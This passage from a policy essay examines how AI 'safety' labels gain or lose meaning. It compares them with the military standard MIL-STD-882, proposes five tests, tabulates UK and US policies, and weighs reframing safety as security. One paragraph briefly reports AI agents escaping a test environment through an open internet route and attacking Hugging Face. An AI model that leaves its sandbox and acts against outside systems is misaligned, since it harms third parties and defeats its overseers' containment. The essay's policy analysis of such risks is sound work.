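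The standard acknowledges that engineers cannot estimate software's failure rate from the history of similar parts, as they can with a brake, so it also considers how much control the software has. If the software can reverse the truck without anyone being able to intervene in time, it falls into the most critical class. The programme must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code and test it in depth, or else record a High risk. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, because its behaviour depends on numbers acquired in training. Green, drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, argues more broadly that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety.

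Khlaaf and Myers West say that nobody can judge a system's safety without knowing its use, and compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements. They are right about a program that recommends targets, because a good score on general puzzles is weak evidence of how often it will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. But the developer of a model with 100 million users can't list all its uses, and a government that waits for a hazard analysis of each use will miss a danger common to all of them. Aviation also suggests a partial solution, because regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, within stated limits. Developers could similarly test a model for general dangers and publish its limits, and whoever builds it into a weapon or a hospital system could then analyse the hazards of that use.

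OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows what each approach might contribute. Nobody at OpenAI intended it, so it would count as a mishap. An engineer who listed the ways the test environment could fail might have found the open route to the internet, but she very probably could not have estimated the chance that hundreds of agents would use that route.

Engineers already supplement the military standard MIL-STD-882E. For example, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that the standard barely defines specific remedies for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from a standard for cars.

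### Five tests

The comparison with MIL-STD-882 suggests some questions to ask about a safety label in AI policy. Nobody has checked these questions against a large set of past cases, so they are a guide to where to look.

A safety label has content only if it excludes something. A reader can test this by naming a system or practice that the label ought to rule out and checking whether the official text does so. A definition of "safe" AI that includes every product already on sale fails this test.

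One test is whether the government has funded the work, since it can call a subject a priority without spending anything on it. The amount should appear in a budget or an appropriations act, and later in contracts.

For a safety label to have content, somebody should be able to stop a release, demand a document or withhold a grant. Voluntary cooperation may work well for years, but the company can withdraw just when its cooperation matters.

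The test for capture is who interprets the term. MIL-STD-882 does poorly on it because the Pentagon rates and accepts its own risks.

Would the label's first advocates recognise the result as what they wanted? Of the five questions, only this one would reveal that a precise, well-funded and compulsory label served a purpose they opposed. Its answer is also the least reliable, because advocates disagree.

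The table applies the questions to the main cases. The last column gives the Gamson outcome closest to each case, based on whether officials accepted the advocates and whether the advocates gained anything.

| Case | What it excludes | Money | Power to refuse or compel | Interpreter | Recognisable to first advocates? | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, under both names | Less advanced systems; bias since 2025 | £100 million at the start | None over companies | Its staff and ministers | The testing, but not a slowdown | Full response on testing |
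| UK Alignment Project | Work outside its two research questions | £27 million | It can refuse a grant | UK AISI | Yes | Full response |
| Research passage in the US Action Plan | Little | None named | None | DARPA and its partners | The topics | Co-optation, unless money follows |
| "Manhattan Project", as applied to Genesis | Nothing | Over $5 billion | Control of the platform | White House and Energy Department | No | Collapse |
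| Order 14409, on AI security | Models with weak cyber-attack skills | Existing budgets | None in the order | National Security Agency | Partly | Pre-emption |
| Order 14434, on "Super Intelligence" | No AI system | None | Only over agencies' wording | White House, unless Congress acts | No | Collapse |
| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue under $500 million | Left to companies | Compels publication | Developers write their own protocols | Partly | Full response, but a weak one |
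| Illinois SB 315 | Smaller developers | Left to companies | Compels a yearly audit | Outside auditors | Largely | Full response or pre-emption |
| White House Accord | Almost nothing | None | None | The signatories | The auditors | Co-optation |

The entries in the last column depend on whose demands one counts. If one counts only the slowdown that Hogarth had asked for, the British case is co-optation. "Collapse" in the Genesis row refers to Hammond's safety proposal, not to Genesis itself, which is doing fairly well. The June order counts as pre-emption because an administration that had mocked talk of safety introduced tests of dangerous models as its own idea.

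None of the nine combines public money, the power to compel developers, and an interpreter independent of both the companies and the executive branch. The British programmes are publicly funded but cannot compel developers, and the state laws compel developers without providing public money.

### What protection costs

A definition in a statute is harder to change than a name, which is why the legal definition of AI survived Trump's renaming. For the same reason, drafting mistakes in a statute are hard to correct. Precise wording also makes a law harder to pass, because legislators who all support "safety" may split over which companies must do what, and a precise label attracts fewer allies. For example, the three AI chief executives who signed the extinction statement did not sign the later call for a ban.

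Numerical thresholds allow outsiders to check compliance, but they can be crude. The military's Remote category covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in a million. If the engineers improved the truck's sensor until there was only one death for every 900,000 trucks, the hazard would be 45 times rarer than before and still count as Serious. According to NDIA's slides, the committee did not have enough levels to give each power of ten its own. People also adjust their behaviour to a threshold. If the law applies from $500 million in revenue, a developer with $499 million has a reason to delay an invoice.

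A named budget line makes a promise visible in the public accounts to supporters and opponents alike. Congress rejected the request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The money might have been approved as part of a general research budget, but then nobody outside the department could easily have traced it. Congress also has to approve a named line again every year.

Independent interpreters protect a safety label from capture if someone other than the companies pays them and they have access to the systems. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on risk thresholds together, but they accept that this can take years or decades. Anyone who expects that by 2028 AI will do months of research unaided will want a provisional threshold now, and it would probably come from the technologists Khlaaf and Myers West distrust.

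Support from both parties helps a policy survive an election. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht complained in February 2025 that Republicans associated American safety policy with Democrats closely enough to attack it, but Democrats did not care about it enough to defend it. He wrote that bipartisan fit "has to be bought". A policy can pass quietly with support from both parties only if it requires little money and little political capital, because otherwise one party will gain by attacking it. Advocates therefore have to give up the demands that require more of either.

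Leicht also warned against alliances of convenience, for example with environmentalists who oppose data centres, because opponents would blame the safety movement for whatever went wrong. Judging by the local ballot results of 2026, this alliance might have done less harm than he feared. A week after the warning, he suggested in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that a more varied field could take more risks and be less vulnerable. If separate groups campaign on chatbots for children and on dangerous models, one can suffer an embarrassing defeat without discrediting the other.

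### Changing the name without changing the agenda

Changing a label is easier than any of this, which explains its appeal. Leicht thought that renaming AI safety "AI security" would fail. He imagined a well-known head of AI safety returning to Congress as head of AI security, with the same warnings about open models and loss of control. People would soon ask what the difference was, and the advocate would need a better answer than "security sounds great to Republicans". In Leicht's view, a new name works only as a sign that the agenda has changed, so advocates should first decide which of their 2023 proposals they are willing to drop.

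Leicht is right about individuals. An aide can find an advocate's old testimony in a minute, and will then doubt the advocate's other claims, including the true ones. Institutions may find it easier to adopt a new name, as UK AISI did. But ministers chose that name, and they changed the programme enough for the name to reflect a real difference. Leicht conceded that a new name might eventually catch on, but thought that the safety movement did not have time to wait.

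*AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*, a reply to Leicht on LessWrong, is more favourable to reframing. A commenter there preferred to state the concern outright and recalled an attempt to rename the field "AINotKillEveryoneism". That name would be difficult to co-opt because ministers couldn't use it to promote projects such as a new data centre, but they would be just as unlikely to use it in a speech.

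Advocates can deal more honestly with officials who care about something else. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends proposals that reduce the risks of AI and "genuinely" serve another political aim, and she rules out slipping safety policies in "under false pretenses". She works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. One of her examples is using AI to develop vaccines, which would appeal to a government interested in innovation and would also help against an engineered pathogen. Another is preparing for an AI-enabled attack on essential infrastructure, which a government should do whatever it believes about extinction.

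An advocate can ask a minister who wants economic growth to fund vaccine research without explaining their whole view of the future. The pitch is honest if the stated benefit justifies the cost, the advocate would admit it if it didn't, and the advocate leaves out nothing that would change the decision. AE Studio came close to being misleading when it gave its warning about superintelligent systems to researchers but left it off its website, because an official deciding how far to rely on the available methods would want to know about it.

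Using an audience's terms can also commit the speaker to them. A reader of Leicht's essay quoted a history of the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists with moral objections to the weapons found they could have influence only by upholding nuclear deterrence instead of questioning it. Equally qualified scientists then disputed whether a ban would work, which weakened the public's image of scientists as objective experts. An advocate who tells a defence committee that alignment will help America win the race may have similar trouble arguing a year later that the race is the danger.
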